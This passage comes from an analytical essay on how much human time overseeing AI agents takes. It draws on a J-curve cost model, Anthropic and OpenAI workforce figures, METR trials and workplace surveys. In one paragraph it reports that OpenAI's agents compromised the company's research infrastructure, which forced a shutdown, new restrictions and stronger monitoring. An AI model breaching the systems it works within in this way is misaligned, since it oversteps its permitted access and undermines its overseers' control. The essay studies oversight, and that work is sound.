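Some oversight work is an investment in the J-curve sense, such as setting up the online shop's automatic invoice comparison or learning which tasks to trust an agent with. The rest, including specifying, approving and checking, recurs with every task.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) argues that AI-assisted software development is at the bottom of a J-curve, because companies have bought the tools but are behind on specification, verification and governance. This is plausible, but all three involve both one-time and recurring oversight work. A team that has learned to write good specifications still has to write a new one for each task.

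Suppose the shop's agents do 1,920 hours of work a year (160 hours a month, as in the earlier example). Its engineers need 240 hours to build tests and monitors and learn what the agents can do. Each hour of the agents' work also needs 0.15 hours of recurring oversight, or 288 hours a year. If the engineers spend all 240 hours in the first year, oversight takes 528 hours that year, or about 0.28 hours per hour of agents' work. In the second year it takes 288 hours, or 0.15 per hour of work.

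The J-curve predicts this fall. A company that studied its oversight only in the first year would overestimate the lasting amount of oversight by more than four-fifths. The J-curve therefore suggests that savings will be delayed, but not that oversight will stay high. It also doesn't explain why the remaining level is 0.15 rather than higher or lower. Someone who expects oversight to stay high needs a different argument, such as that checking time grows in proportion to the length of the work.

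### What if the procedures have to be rebuilt?

Organizations may have to make this investment repeatedly. A new factory layout could last for many years, but AI models and tools change every few months. A team that spends the spring learning where one model fails may have to start again with its successor in the summer.

The J-curve model allows for this by giving every kind of capital a depreciation rate, δ, which is the share of its value lost each year. To keep a stock of procedures *K* in working order, a company has to put in δ*K* hours every year. With *r* for recurring oversight per hour of work and *w* for the hours of work agents do in a year, oversight per hour of work settles at

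r + δK/w

If procedures last three months, the company has to rebuild them four times a year, so δ is 4. The table uses the shop's figures of *r* = 0.15 and *K* = 240 hours.

| How long procedures last | Rebuilding per year | Oversight per hour of work, with 1,920 hours of work a year | Oversight per hour of work, with 5,760 hours of work a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 60 hours | 0.18 | 0.16 |
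| 1 year | 240 hours | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| 3 months | 960 hours | 0.65 | 0.32 |

If the shop has to rebuild everything every three months, its start-up work becomes permanent and takes more time than all its recurring oversight. Giving the agents three times as much work halves the oversight per hour of work, because the same procedures cover more tasks. Large users of agents should therefore be less affected by rapid change than small ones, as long as the extra work is similar enough for the same procedures to cover it.

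The three-month case is probably too pessimistic for most teams, because some procedures outlast the model. The invoice comparison tests the shop's software, so it works whichever agent changed the code, until the shop changes how it calculates invoices. An engineer's knowledge of an agent's weaknesses is useful only while the shop uses that agent, and may be unreliable even then, since Rabanser and colleagues found that many models did worse when only the wording of a request changed. A team can therefore slow depreciation by putting more effort into tests of results and less into workarounds for one model's faults.

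A procedure may also become obsolete because nobody needs it any more. If a new model stops making a certain mistake, the team can drop the check for it without building a replacement. Newer agents can also help write tests and monitors, which reduces *K*, although someone still has to make sure the tests measure the right thing.

But *K* may grow as companies give agents new kinds of work. A company that trusts agents with invoices this year may want them to negotiate with suppliers next year, and its invoice tests won't help with that. Software is a precedent for such a long build-up. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that its J-curve began in the 1990s and had not turned upward by 2017, because companies kept increasing their investment in software faster than their investment in other capital. A company that keeps finding new uses for agents could likewise keep building procedures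 for many years, even once overseeing the older uses takes little work.

Nobody seems to have measured how long procedures for overseeing agents last. A company could find out by recording the hours its staff spend building and rebuilding them, separately from the hours they spend on individual tasks. If the hours spent on procedures, divided by the hours of work agents do, fall after the first year and stay low through several changes of model, the work was mostly one-time setup. If that ratio jumps with each new model, the procedures are going out of date and having to be rebuilt. A rise in total meta-work, such as Anthropic has seen, fits either pattern, because agents are also doing more work.

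## What has happened to supervision inside the AI companies?

Anthropic and OpenAI develop agents and use them for much of their own engineering and research. Both companies published figures on this in autumn 2026, shortly after their agents' combined running time had overtaken their employees' working hours, in March across Anthropic and during the summer in OpenAI's research organization. The figures therefore offer an early view of how people spend their workdays after a company hands a large amount of work to agents.

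### Six agent-hours for every working hour

Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's staff in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*. According to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a detailed Chinese news report, the study used employment records, logs of AI use, measures of output, staff surveys, internal messages, calendars and interviewers' scorecards on job applicants. It also included 17 long interviews with employees.

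By August, interactive agents, which employees direct, were working six hours for every hour employees worked. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) gives a ratio of 19 to one for the research teams. Counting agents that run entirely on their own would raise both figures.

Because these are agent-hours, the ratio doesn't measure how much human work the agents replaced or how much attention employees gave them. It would be six to one whether employees spent one hour a day on their agents or seven.

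### Why agents spend most of their time waiting

Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents spend about 80% of the elapsed time in interactive sessions waiting for a person. This does not mean that supervision takes much human labour, because people can do other things while an agent waits. If an agent works for two hours and asks a question at 5 p.m., and an engineer spends one minute answering it at nine the next morning, the agent has waited for 16 of the 18 hours, or 89% of the session. Meetings and lunch breaks also add to the waiting time.

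Waiting also increases when people run more agents than their fan-out, even if each agent needs no more attention than before. If each agent works for 12 minutes and then needs three minutes of an engineer's time, an engineer with 20 agents takes an hour to attend to them all. Each agent then waits for 48 minutes of every hour, or 80% of the time, which matches what Anthropic found.

Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It may not matter much, since a waiting agent produces no text and so costs little. A delay matters mainly when someone needs the result. The waiting supports the study's conclusion that human attention now limits how much the agents get done, but it doesn't measure how many hours of attention they use.

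People spend some of those hours deciding which agent to answer first. One Anthropic engineer compared the agents to small children, who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. Olsen and Wood saw the same problem with robots, where choosing took longer as the number of machines grew. Anthropic's staff have tried to reduce the time spent choosing by building an agent that sorts the other agents' requests.

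### More text than anyone can read

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how long it would take each employee to read everything their interactive agents write. Hochstein gives the results by department, along with the assumptions behind them, which are that a token, the unit of text a language model produces, equals three-quarters of a word and that people read 250 words a minute.

| Department | Reading time per employee per week | Words per week | Share of a 40-hour week |
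|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours | 180,000 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours | 390,000 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours | 645,000 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 hours | 6.4 million | 1,060% |

A week has 168 hours, so nobody in engineering and research reads it all. An engineer could read about 9% of it in 40 hours of doing nothing else, or 2% in ten hours. The estimate of reading time assumes 250 words a minute and may be low, because most people read unfamiliar code more slowly than prose.

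The 424-hour figure is a poor estimate of how much oversight the agents need, because much of what they write is intermediate work, such as commands, test results and code they later replace. A manager wouldn't ask a human engineer for a transcript of every attempt either. But the figure does mean engineers must already rely on something other than reading everything, such as tests, summaries or other agents' reviews. How safe that is depends on how good those substitutes are. The lawyers could still read everything in 26 hours a week, but that would leave them only 14 hours for other work.

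### Meta-work

Employees have responded by doing more meta-work, such as writing specifications for multi-agent jobs, having one agent review another's work, and giving agents performance reviews. Meta-work made up about 10% of their interactive sessions in autumn 2025 and 22% in spring 2026. Hochstein reports that the share was highest in the infrastructure teams, at 29%.

The 22% figure is a share of sessions, although some reports have presented it as a share of working time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, states that employees spend about 22% of their time managing agents. The two shares can differ widely. Suppose an employee opens 50 sessions a week, 11 of them for meta-work. Meta-work takes up about 2% of a 40-hour week if each of those 11 sessions needs five minutes of attention, and about 14% if each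 needs half an hour.

The share also leaves out most oversight work. In the other 78% of sessions, employees still have to explain what they want, redirect the agent and decide whether to accept the result, so an employee could spend most of the week on oversight but very little of it on meta-work.

It is harder to tell whether meta-work has grown faster than the work it supports. For every 100 ordinary sessions, employees held about 11 meta-work sessions in the autumn and 28 in the spring, about 2.5 times as many. Meta-work per unit of work would still have fallen if an ordinary session in the spring covered more than 2.5 times as much work as one in the autumn, and meta-work sessions took as long as before. This is possible, because models improved a lot over those months, but the session counts don't show whether it happened.

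Anthropic's staff also keep written standing instructions for their agents. Dominguez reports that these grew in number from a few hundred to 8,500 in a year. The company roughly tripled in size in that time, so the number per employee rose severalfold. This looks like the investment in procedures that the J-curve predicts. But the count doesn't show how many hours people spent writing the instructions or how many are out of date.

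### What the output gains imply about oversight

The output figures better indicate how much time oversight can be taking. If employees produce more in the same working hours, they must spend less time on each unit of output, and that time includes all their oversight work. The first column of figures in the table comes from Dominguez. The baseline for commits (sets of code changes that an engineer saves to a project) is December 2025.

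| Measure of output | Growth per employee | Human time per unit, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per engineer | 5.1 times | 20% |
| Queries per data scientist | 3.1 times | 32% |
| Contracts per legal employee | 3.1 times | 32% |
| Deals per salesperson | 1.7 times | 59% |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4 times | 71% |

An engineer's working week now covers 5.1 times as many commits as in December. Even if engineers did nothing but oversee agents, they could spend at most a fifth as long on each commit as they did then. The actual oversight time should be lower, because engineers also attend meetings and do some work themselves. This upper limit is close to the 0.25 hours of oversight per hour of work in the online shop example.

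The limit depends on the commit figure, which Dominguez trusts least of all the study's numbers. If today's commits contain half as much work as December's, the limit rises from 20% to 39%. Many engineers also had AI help in December, so the comparison is with AI-assisted work.

Other counts of code vary even more. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, reported that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. According to an October securities filing reported by Infobae, code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level, and Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Even if the two figures count code slightly differently, it is hard to believe that engineers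 became more than five times as productive from one quarter to the next.

Output might also have grown for reasons other than agents. Anthropic's sales rose very quickly in 2026, and a salesperson closes more deals when more customers want the product. Wilmers and colleagues therefore compared 192 engineers who adopted coding agents with 74 who had not yet adopted them. Their method adjusts for lasting differences between engineers and for changes that affected everyone in a given month. For example, if adopters went from ten commits a month to 30 while the others went from ten to 14, the estimated effect of agents would be 16 extra commits a month. They found a large and statistically significant increase in output after adoption.

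But engineers weren't assigned to the two groups at random. An engineer might start using an agent after moving from hunting obscure bugs to converting a large body of old code, which produces many commits with or without an agent. The method can't correct for a change like this, because it affects one person and happens at the same time as adoption. Those who held off may also have had work that was poorly suited to agents. The comparison is decent evidence that agents raised output for the people who chose them, but the gain may be smaller for everyone else.

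More commits would mean little if people later had to undo them. The study compared code that agents wrote with code that the same employee wrote by hand in the same month and part of the codebase. The share removed or reverted within 90 days did not differ significantly, so engineers don't seem to be saving time now by creating more repair work for the next three months. However, the test would miss faults that nobody noticed. It also covers only code that had already passed whatever review the engineers gave it, so it can't show that they could have skipped that review.

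Employees have used the time that agents save per commit to do more work. In a survey of 132 engineers and researchers in August 2025, Anthropic (2025) found that 27% of the work people did with Claude would not otherwise have been done, such as building small tools and dashboards. More than half of those surveyed could "fully delegate" at most a fifth of their work. For most types of task, people reported spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Some spent much more time on tasks with Claude than without it, often because they had to clean up code they hadn't written and didn't fully understand.

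Some of the time also goes to meetings with colleagues. The median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, partly because the company has grown. The increase is 16% among technical staff who don't manage anyone.

Anthropic has also shifted its technical hiring away from junior people, who fell from 27% of hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026, while interviewers paid more attention to judgment and the ability to work independently. If overseeing agents takes experienced people, an hour of oversight costs more than an hour of the junior work it replaces. Hochstein adds that senior engineers start out as junior ones, so an industry that stops hiring beginners will eventually run short of supervisors.

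### What OpenAI's staff still do

OpenAI reported in September that its research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this is running time, including that of subagents, which are agents that other agents start. It equals 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day. The ratio is lower than Anthropic's six to one, and much lower than the 19 to one in Anthropic's research teams. But the companies count different agents and different groups of staff, so the lower ratio doesn't show that OpenAI relies on agents less.

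OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose from January to July in several of these groups. But over the most recent six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group involved at least one intervention.

This allows a rough comparison with METR's horizons. If more than half of the successes needed help, fewer than half of all the tasks in that group succeeded without it. OpenAI's agents therefore had an unaided 50% horizon of less than eight hours on the company's own research, averaged over the period. By then, METR was reporting horizons of 12 hours or more for the best models. The gap would be smaller if researchers sometimes stepped in unnecessarily, which they may well have done.

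OpenAI counted interventions, however, so its figures don't show how much time people spent on them. On a six-hour task, a researcher might spend ten minutes redirecting the agent, which is less than 3% of the time, or two hours understanding what went wrong, which is a third. The figures also exclude tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine, and these are probably harder than average for people to check too.

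The strongest evidence that agents have saved human labour is a drop in requests for technical support. Several OpenAI teams held office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for help, and OpenAI knows of no other channel staffed by people that took over the questions. Over the same months, experiments per researcher rose to a record, so each experiment seems to need less help from colleagues.

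Unlike the ratios of agent-hours, the drop in posts shows people doing less of something they used to do. They probably save less time than the drop suggests, because a researcher who no longer asks a colleague now spends some time working through the problem with an agent. Improvements to OpenAI's infrastructure could also explain part of the decline. Even so, agents took over work that had required two people's attention, and the people who used to help are mostly no longer needed for it.

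Agents also created oversight work at OpenAI that didn't belong to any single task, so the company's count of interventions, or any estimate based on task records alone, would not include it. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service that it used to run training, then restored it with many more restrictions. Research teams had to rebuild their workflows. The company also paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while staff strengthened the research environments and extended the monitoring.

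### Is human attention slowing research down?

If human attention limits what agents can do, it might also limit how fast these companies improve their models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or three times that earlier rate. They tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

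The estimate rests mainly on an index of benchmark scores, which gives 1.9 times the earlier rate. That figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the data, and falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power for training did not cause the acceleration.

Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic found that human attention is the bottleneck, but both findings can be true if each hour of attention covers more work as models improve. Attention would then limit output at any moment without stopping it from growing. Anthropic also tripled its staff in a year, which gave it about three times as many hours of attention. A company that couldn't hire so fast might reach the limit sooner.

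Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion about bottlenecks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" to protect information that could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of various bottlenecks. METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to disclose the redactions, so its judgment deserves some weight, but readers have to take the part most relevant to supervision on trust.

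People also remain involved in the most important research. METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the central parts of model training entirely on its own, although researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The rise suggests that people have handed over many decisions as well as the typing. But Claude led this work under human supervision, so 26% is not the share of human labour that the company saved. If people spent 45 minutes supervising each hour of that work, for example, they would have saved only 6.5 hours out of every 100.

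The 26% also comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Asking employees has problems too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey that Anthropic used in an earlier risk report and judged it weak evidence because of its small sample, the framing of its questions and people's difficulty giving calibrated answers. Records of how employees spend their hours would be more useful than either kind of rating.

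### Do these companies show what others can expect?

Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy. Some of its changes have already appeared elsewhere. For *Working with AI* (2026), three Anthropic economists who also worked on the study of the company's staff conducted 66 interviews about AI at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses of AI often involved reorganising jobs around it. Because these companies are Anthropic's customers, the interviews leave out firms that tried agents and gave up.

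Anthropic and OpenAI also have advantages that most companies lack. Their staff know the models unusually well and can use new ones before the public does. Much of their work is software, which is easier to test than most office work. They can afford to run agents on a scale that few others could justify. By mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computing a day at customer prices, which would come to more than $150,000 over 250 working days.

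Both companies profit when others believe that agents do a lot of work. Anthropic published its workforce study about a month before its shares began trading, and researchers who spoke to the Guardian questioned the company's motives. OpenAI's *The work now within reach* repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays while arguing that customers will spend more as they find more uses for AI. The profit motive may affect which figures the companies choose to publish, though it doesn't make those figures false, and some findings are unflattering, such as how often OpenAI's agents needed help. Running time is easy to count and sounds impressive, but a manager deciding whether to buy agents would find it more useful to know how many hours employees spend correcting them.

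Companies have conflicting incentives. One that has promised stricter safeguards once AI automates enough of its research has a reason to report less automation. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

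These two companies may differ from other firms most in how much extra work they can find. An AI company always has more experiments to run, so when agents reduce the supervision each one needs, researchers run more of them and stay just as busy. A payroll office has a fixed number of payslips to produce each month, so if agents halve the oversight each payslip needs, its staff will spend half as long on oversight. Total oversight could therefore fall at the payroll office while it keeps rising at Anthropic, even if agents need the same oversight per unit of work in both places.

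## What do trials and surveys at other workplaces show?

Few employers log how long their agents run or how often people step in, so evidence about supervision outside the AI companies comes from experiments, usage records, interviews and surveys. The experiments deserve the most weight because researchers choose at random when people get AI help, but most tested tools that are now old.

### METR's 2025 trial of experienced programmers

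The best-known trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), ran from February to June 2025. It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks that their projects needed, such as bug fixes. The tasks averaged two hours each, and a simulated coin flip decided whether the programmers could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

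Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI, or about 23 extra minutes on a two-hour task. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even after the study they believed it had made them 20% faster. Economics experts had predicted savings of 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Screen recordings show that, with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and instead spent time prompting, waiting for output and reviewing it. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output took 9% of their time and waiting took 4%. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they spent some of that time on code they never used. These figures leave out the time colleagues spent reviewing the finished changes, because METR counted only the programmers' own hours.

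The slowdown was larger on tasks that the programmers knew well. This fits the example of the online shop, where overseeing an agent takes more time than an expert would need to do the task, but less than a newcomer would.

The 19% figure is weak evidence about today's agents, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of only about an hour. It also didn't hold in every trial of older tools. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with 96 Google engineers in which AI cut time on a complex task by about 21%, though with a wide margin of error. METR's more lasting finding is that people can misjudge the time AI saves them by about 40 percentage points, which is a reason to be careful with every survey that asks people to estimate it.

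### Why the follow-up was hard to interpret

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 programmers from the first | −18% | −38% to +9% |
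| Second trial, 47 new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data alone can't show that AI saved time. METR believes it did, and that the true savings were larger than these figures, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks in case the coin flip ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

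A trial can miss a large effect if participants hold back the tasks that AI would speed up. For example, a programmer might have ten two-hour tasks. If AI would cut four of them to half an hour each and make no difference to the other six, it would reduce the total from 20 hours to 14, a saving of 30%. But if the programmer submitted only the other six, the trial would show no saving.

The second trial had another problem, which affects any attempt to measure oversight. Some programmers worked on something else while an agent ran, and then struggled to say how long each task had taken. If an agent runs for 50 minutes and its supervisor spends another ten minutes on the task, recording the full hour overstates the human time sixfold. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this kind of trial unreliable because of both problems.

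### Human time with two successive models

METR's newest experiment avoids both problems by giving everyone the same task and counting only the time they actively work (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, November 30, 2026). Participants had eight hours to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

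This is the most direct evidence so far that a better model reduces the human time a piece of work needs, here by 45%. But active time includes both oversight and work that people do themselves. Suppose people with the older model spent five hours supervising it and three hours writing code by hand, while people with the newer one spent four hours supervising and 24 minutes writing code. Their active time would fall by 45%, but the time they spent on oversight by only 20%.

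The experiment was also a pilot with a single task, which suits agents because a computer can measure how fast a program runs. A better model might save less on a task whose result takes longer to judge.

### Larger studies of office work

Studies with thousands of participants have mostly looked at chatbots and assistants, which need a person at every step. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) summarises two of them. In a randomised experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 organisations, people who actively used an AI assistant spent about two fewer hours a week on email, but the researchers found no wider change in how they divided their time. In the other study, 5,172 customer-support workers resolved 15% more issues per hour with AI suggestions, so each issue took about 13% less of their time, including any time spent judging the suggestions.

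*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations to official records of their pay and hours. Workers reported that chatbots saved them about 3% of their time, but the records showed no measurable change in their hours or earnings. About 8% of workers had gained new tasks because of chatbots, including some who didn't use them, such as teachers who now had to look out for homework written by AI. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before most workplaces had agents.

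Early reports from firms showed similar results. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and more than 80% of firms reported no effect from AI on productivity or employment over the previous three years. Because the reported effects are so small, firm-wide surveys can't show much about how the work of oversight is changing.

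The effect is larger in software, but it is smaller for releases than for coding. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*, the economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI tools raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, but the number of projects by only 50% and releases by 30%. With a 180% increase, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

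The researchers attribute this to steps that people still do after the code is written. If they are right, faster coding has shifted the delay to later work, which includes checking. But the extra code may also have been less useful, since the additional apps didn't bring a matching rise in downloads or user reviews. The study measures output at each stage, so it can't show how many hours people spent on the later stages.

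### Estimating oversight from transcripts

In an exploratory study, METR analysed 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions run by seven of its technical staff in January 2026. For each day, a language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the successful work. METR divided this estimate by the time the person had spent with the agent to measure time savings. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another.

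The inverse of these figures approximates oversight per unit of work. A saving of 1.5 times means 0.67 hours of human time for each hour of work, and a saving of 13 times means 0.08. The method includes the time people spent on setting up agents and on failed attempts but counts neither as output, as a company should.

The true values are probably higher. In METR's checks, the model's estimates of how long the work would have taken by hand were usually longer than people's. METR measured human time by counting every ten-minute period in which the person typed at least one message. This method counts a one-word reply as ten minutes but leaves out half an hour of silent reading or a colleague's review the next day. In a sample of one person's code changes, about 47% of the estimated working time also went on things that person wouldn't have done without AI.

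The person with the largest savings averaged at least 2.3 agents at a time, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. Running more agents may have reduced the attention each hour of work needed, as the fan-out formula predicts when agents can work alone for long enough. But METR can't rule out that this person had more work suited to agents, or that the extra tasks were less valuable.

Few people run many agents at once. Jellyfish, which sells software for managing engineering teams, examined 30 days of Claude Code use in *Measuring AI Agent Concurrency* and found that 84% of users never ran more than two sessions at once. Even those who ran several spent over 80% of their active time with only one session active. Jellyfish suggests that human attention limits how many sessions people run.

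Light use explains part of the result, though. The median person who never ran more than one session was active for only 0.7 hours in the month, and so had little reason to start a second, while the median person who had run four or more was active for 32.5 hours. The data also exclude any subagents that a session started. Still, Wilmers and colleagues counted six hours of agent work for every employee hour at Anthropic, which is far from typical.

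### Who makes the decisions in a coding session?

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers far more people than METR's transcripts. It analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and judged who made them. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

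These percentages describe how people and Claude divide decisions, but not how much work either does. An engineer who makes seven of a session's ten planning decisions might need five minutes for them or a whole afternoon. If a better model takes on jobs with 30 planning decisions, the engineer could still make 70% of them, which would be 21 decisions instead of seven. Claude's share of execution decisions also doesn't show how many of its decisions a person later checked.

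In Anthropic's study, a typical session has about four prompts, and after each one Claude takes about ten actions and writes an average of 2,400 words. Four such turns would produce 9,600 words, which would take about 38 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The study doesn't measure how much of this people read.

The amount of work an agent does per prompt varies with the user's expertise. Each prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output when users showed little knowledge of the task, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words when they showed expert knowledge. Expert sessions were also about twice as likely to end in success backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests. However, experts may take longer to write each prompt and have more output to read afterwards.

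One trend suggests that people are spending less of their effort on repairs. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% in seven months, while the estimated value of the average session rose by 27%. People probably wrote some of the broken code, so this share doesn't directly measure how often agents make mistakes.

The study also leaves out work that agents do without a conversation. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that 77% of business use through its programming interface was automation, compared with about half of use on its website. Suppose an employee at first guides the agents that prepare a company's weekly sales report. When the company later lets the agents prepare it unattended, those easy sessions disappear from the data. The remaining sessions then need more supervision on average, even though the company's employees do less supervision in total.

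### Interviews at 58 companies

Anthropic published interviews with companies in November 2026 and grouped their experiences into automation directed from the top, experiments by employees, and jobs reorganised around AI. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* that the researchers chose companies for variety, not to represent the economy. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what kinds of oversight work exist than of how common they are.

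Top-down automation rarely removed the need for people. According to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese report on the study, two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI and nine had cut outsourcing, but only two had fully automated jobs and laid people off. One chief investment officer discovered that an AI-generated financial forecast relied on outdated assumptions, which checking the arithmetic wouldn't have revealed.

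Newer models have not removed this limit. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and no model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. An employer with similar standards would still need someone to check and improve the models' work.

Employees' own experiments created a different problem, because other people often had to deal with the output. Some heavy users sent the IT department seven-page instructions written by AI, or emailed the whole company with Claude's help. Interviewees called these "Claude grenades". Such a message may take seconds to produce, but each reader needs several minutes to work out what it means. A survey that asks senders how much time they saved will miss the time readers spent.

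The need for maintenance also limited the experiments. A quality inspector at a chemical plant, with no programming experience, built a program that monitors filtration rates. Someone has to keep such programs working after the people who built them move on. The operations director of a large law firm planned to build a recruitment dashboard the same way, but dropped the idea after working out the cost.

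Employees may also not tell their employers about the time that experiments save. One executive found that employees kept quiet because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week they had gained walking their dogs. Huxiu reports that only 7% of the uses with a clear benefit directly helped employees, while 55% raised the company's output. People who expect their employer to take back the time they save have a reason to underreport it, which could make oversight look more burdensome than it is.

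Employers can deliberately add oversight when they reorganise jobs. Some law firms now have junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, so that the juniors learn the judgment they used to gain by writing drafts themselves. Two people then spend time checking one document, but part of that time goes to training future supervisors.

Coordination between departments can hold back even very productive teams. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) says executives told him about teams of two or three people who had become 10 to 100 times more productive with AI and were straining the rest of the company. If such a team finishes ten projects in the time one used to take, the legal department may have ten contracts to review. Mollick offers no measurements, but the executives' stories match what the interviewees said about colleagues having to handle the output.

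### What workers report

Surveys reach more people, but their estimates of time saved by AI vary widely. In March 2026, the U.S. Census Bureau asked people who had used AI at work in the past week how many extra hours they would have needed without it (*About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week*, 2026). A quarter answered less than one hour, and 31% answered one to two hours. The consulting firm BCG (2026) found that 52% of respondents saved at least eight hours a week. Its analysis covered 8,989 regular AI users, who have more opportunity to save time than someone who tried it once that week. Neither figure measures how much time people spend checking AI's work.

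Survey answers also depend on the wording of the question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. METR expected a gap like this because people use AI for extra tasks that matter less. The sample came partly from METR staff's professional networks, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew how badly programmers had misjudged their speed in the 2025 trial.

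Saving time at one stage of work may also cause delays at a later one. If a laboratory can test five ideas a month and AI raises the number it generates from six to 20, the backlog of untested ideas grows much faster. The scientists do no more testing than before, but they may spend more time choosing which five to test, and a poor choice could waste a month of laboratory work.

The most direct figure for time spent supervising AI comes from a survey by Glean, a software company that sells AI. The Miami Herald's *AI is cutting hours of office work* reports that workers saved about 11 hours a week with AI and spent more than six hours "botsitting", which means checking its output, fixing mistakes and rerunning prompts. People Matters identifies the source as the Work AI Index 2026, a survey of 6,000 full-time digital workers in the US, the UK and Australia that Glean conducted with researchers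 from Notre Dame, Stanford and UC Berkeley.

It isn't clear whether the 11 hours are what remains after subtracting the six. If they are, AI did about 17 hours of work for six hours of oversight, or about 0.35 hours of oversight per hour of work. If they aren't, the ratio is 6 ÷ 11, or about 0.55, and workers gained only five hours. Either way, the estimate relies on workers' memory of two quantities they find hard to judge. A single survey also can't show whether oversight time is rising or falling.

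Aigazine reports that 48% of the general workers in another Anthropic study, which used an AI interviewer, expected their jobs to shift towards supervising AI. This is even weaker evidence, because it reflects how people imagine their future work more than how they spend their time now.

### Longer queues for code review

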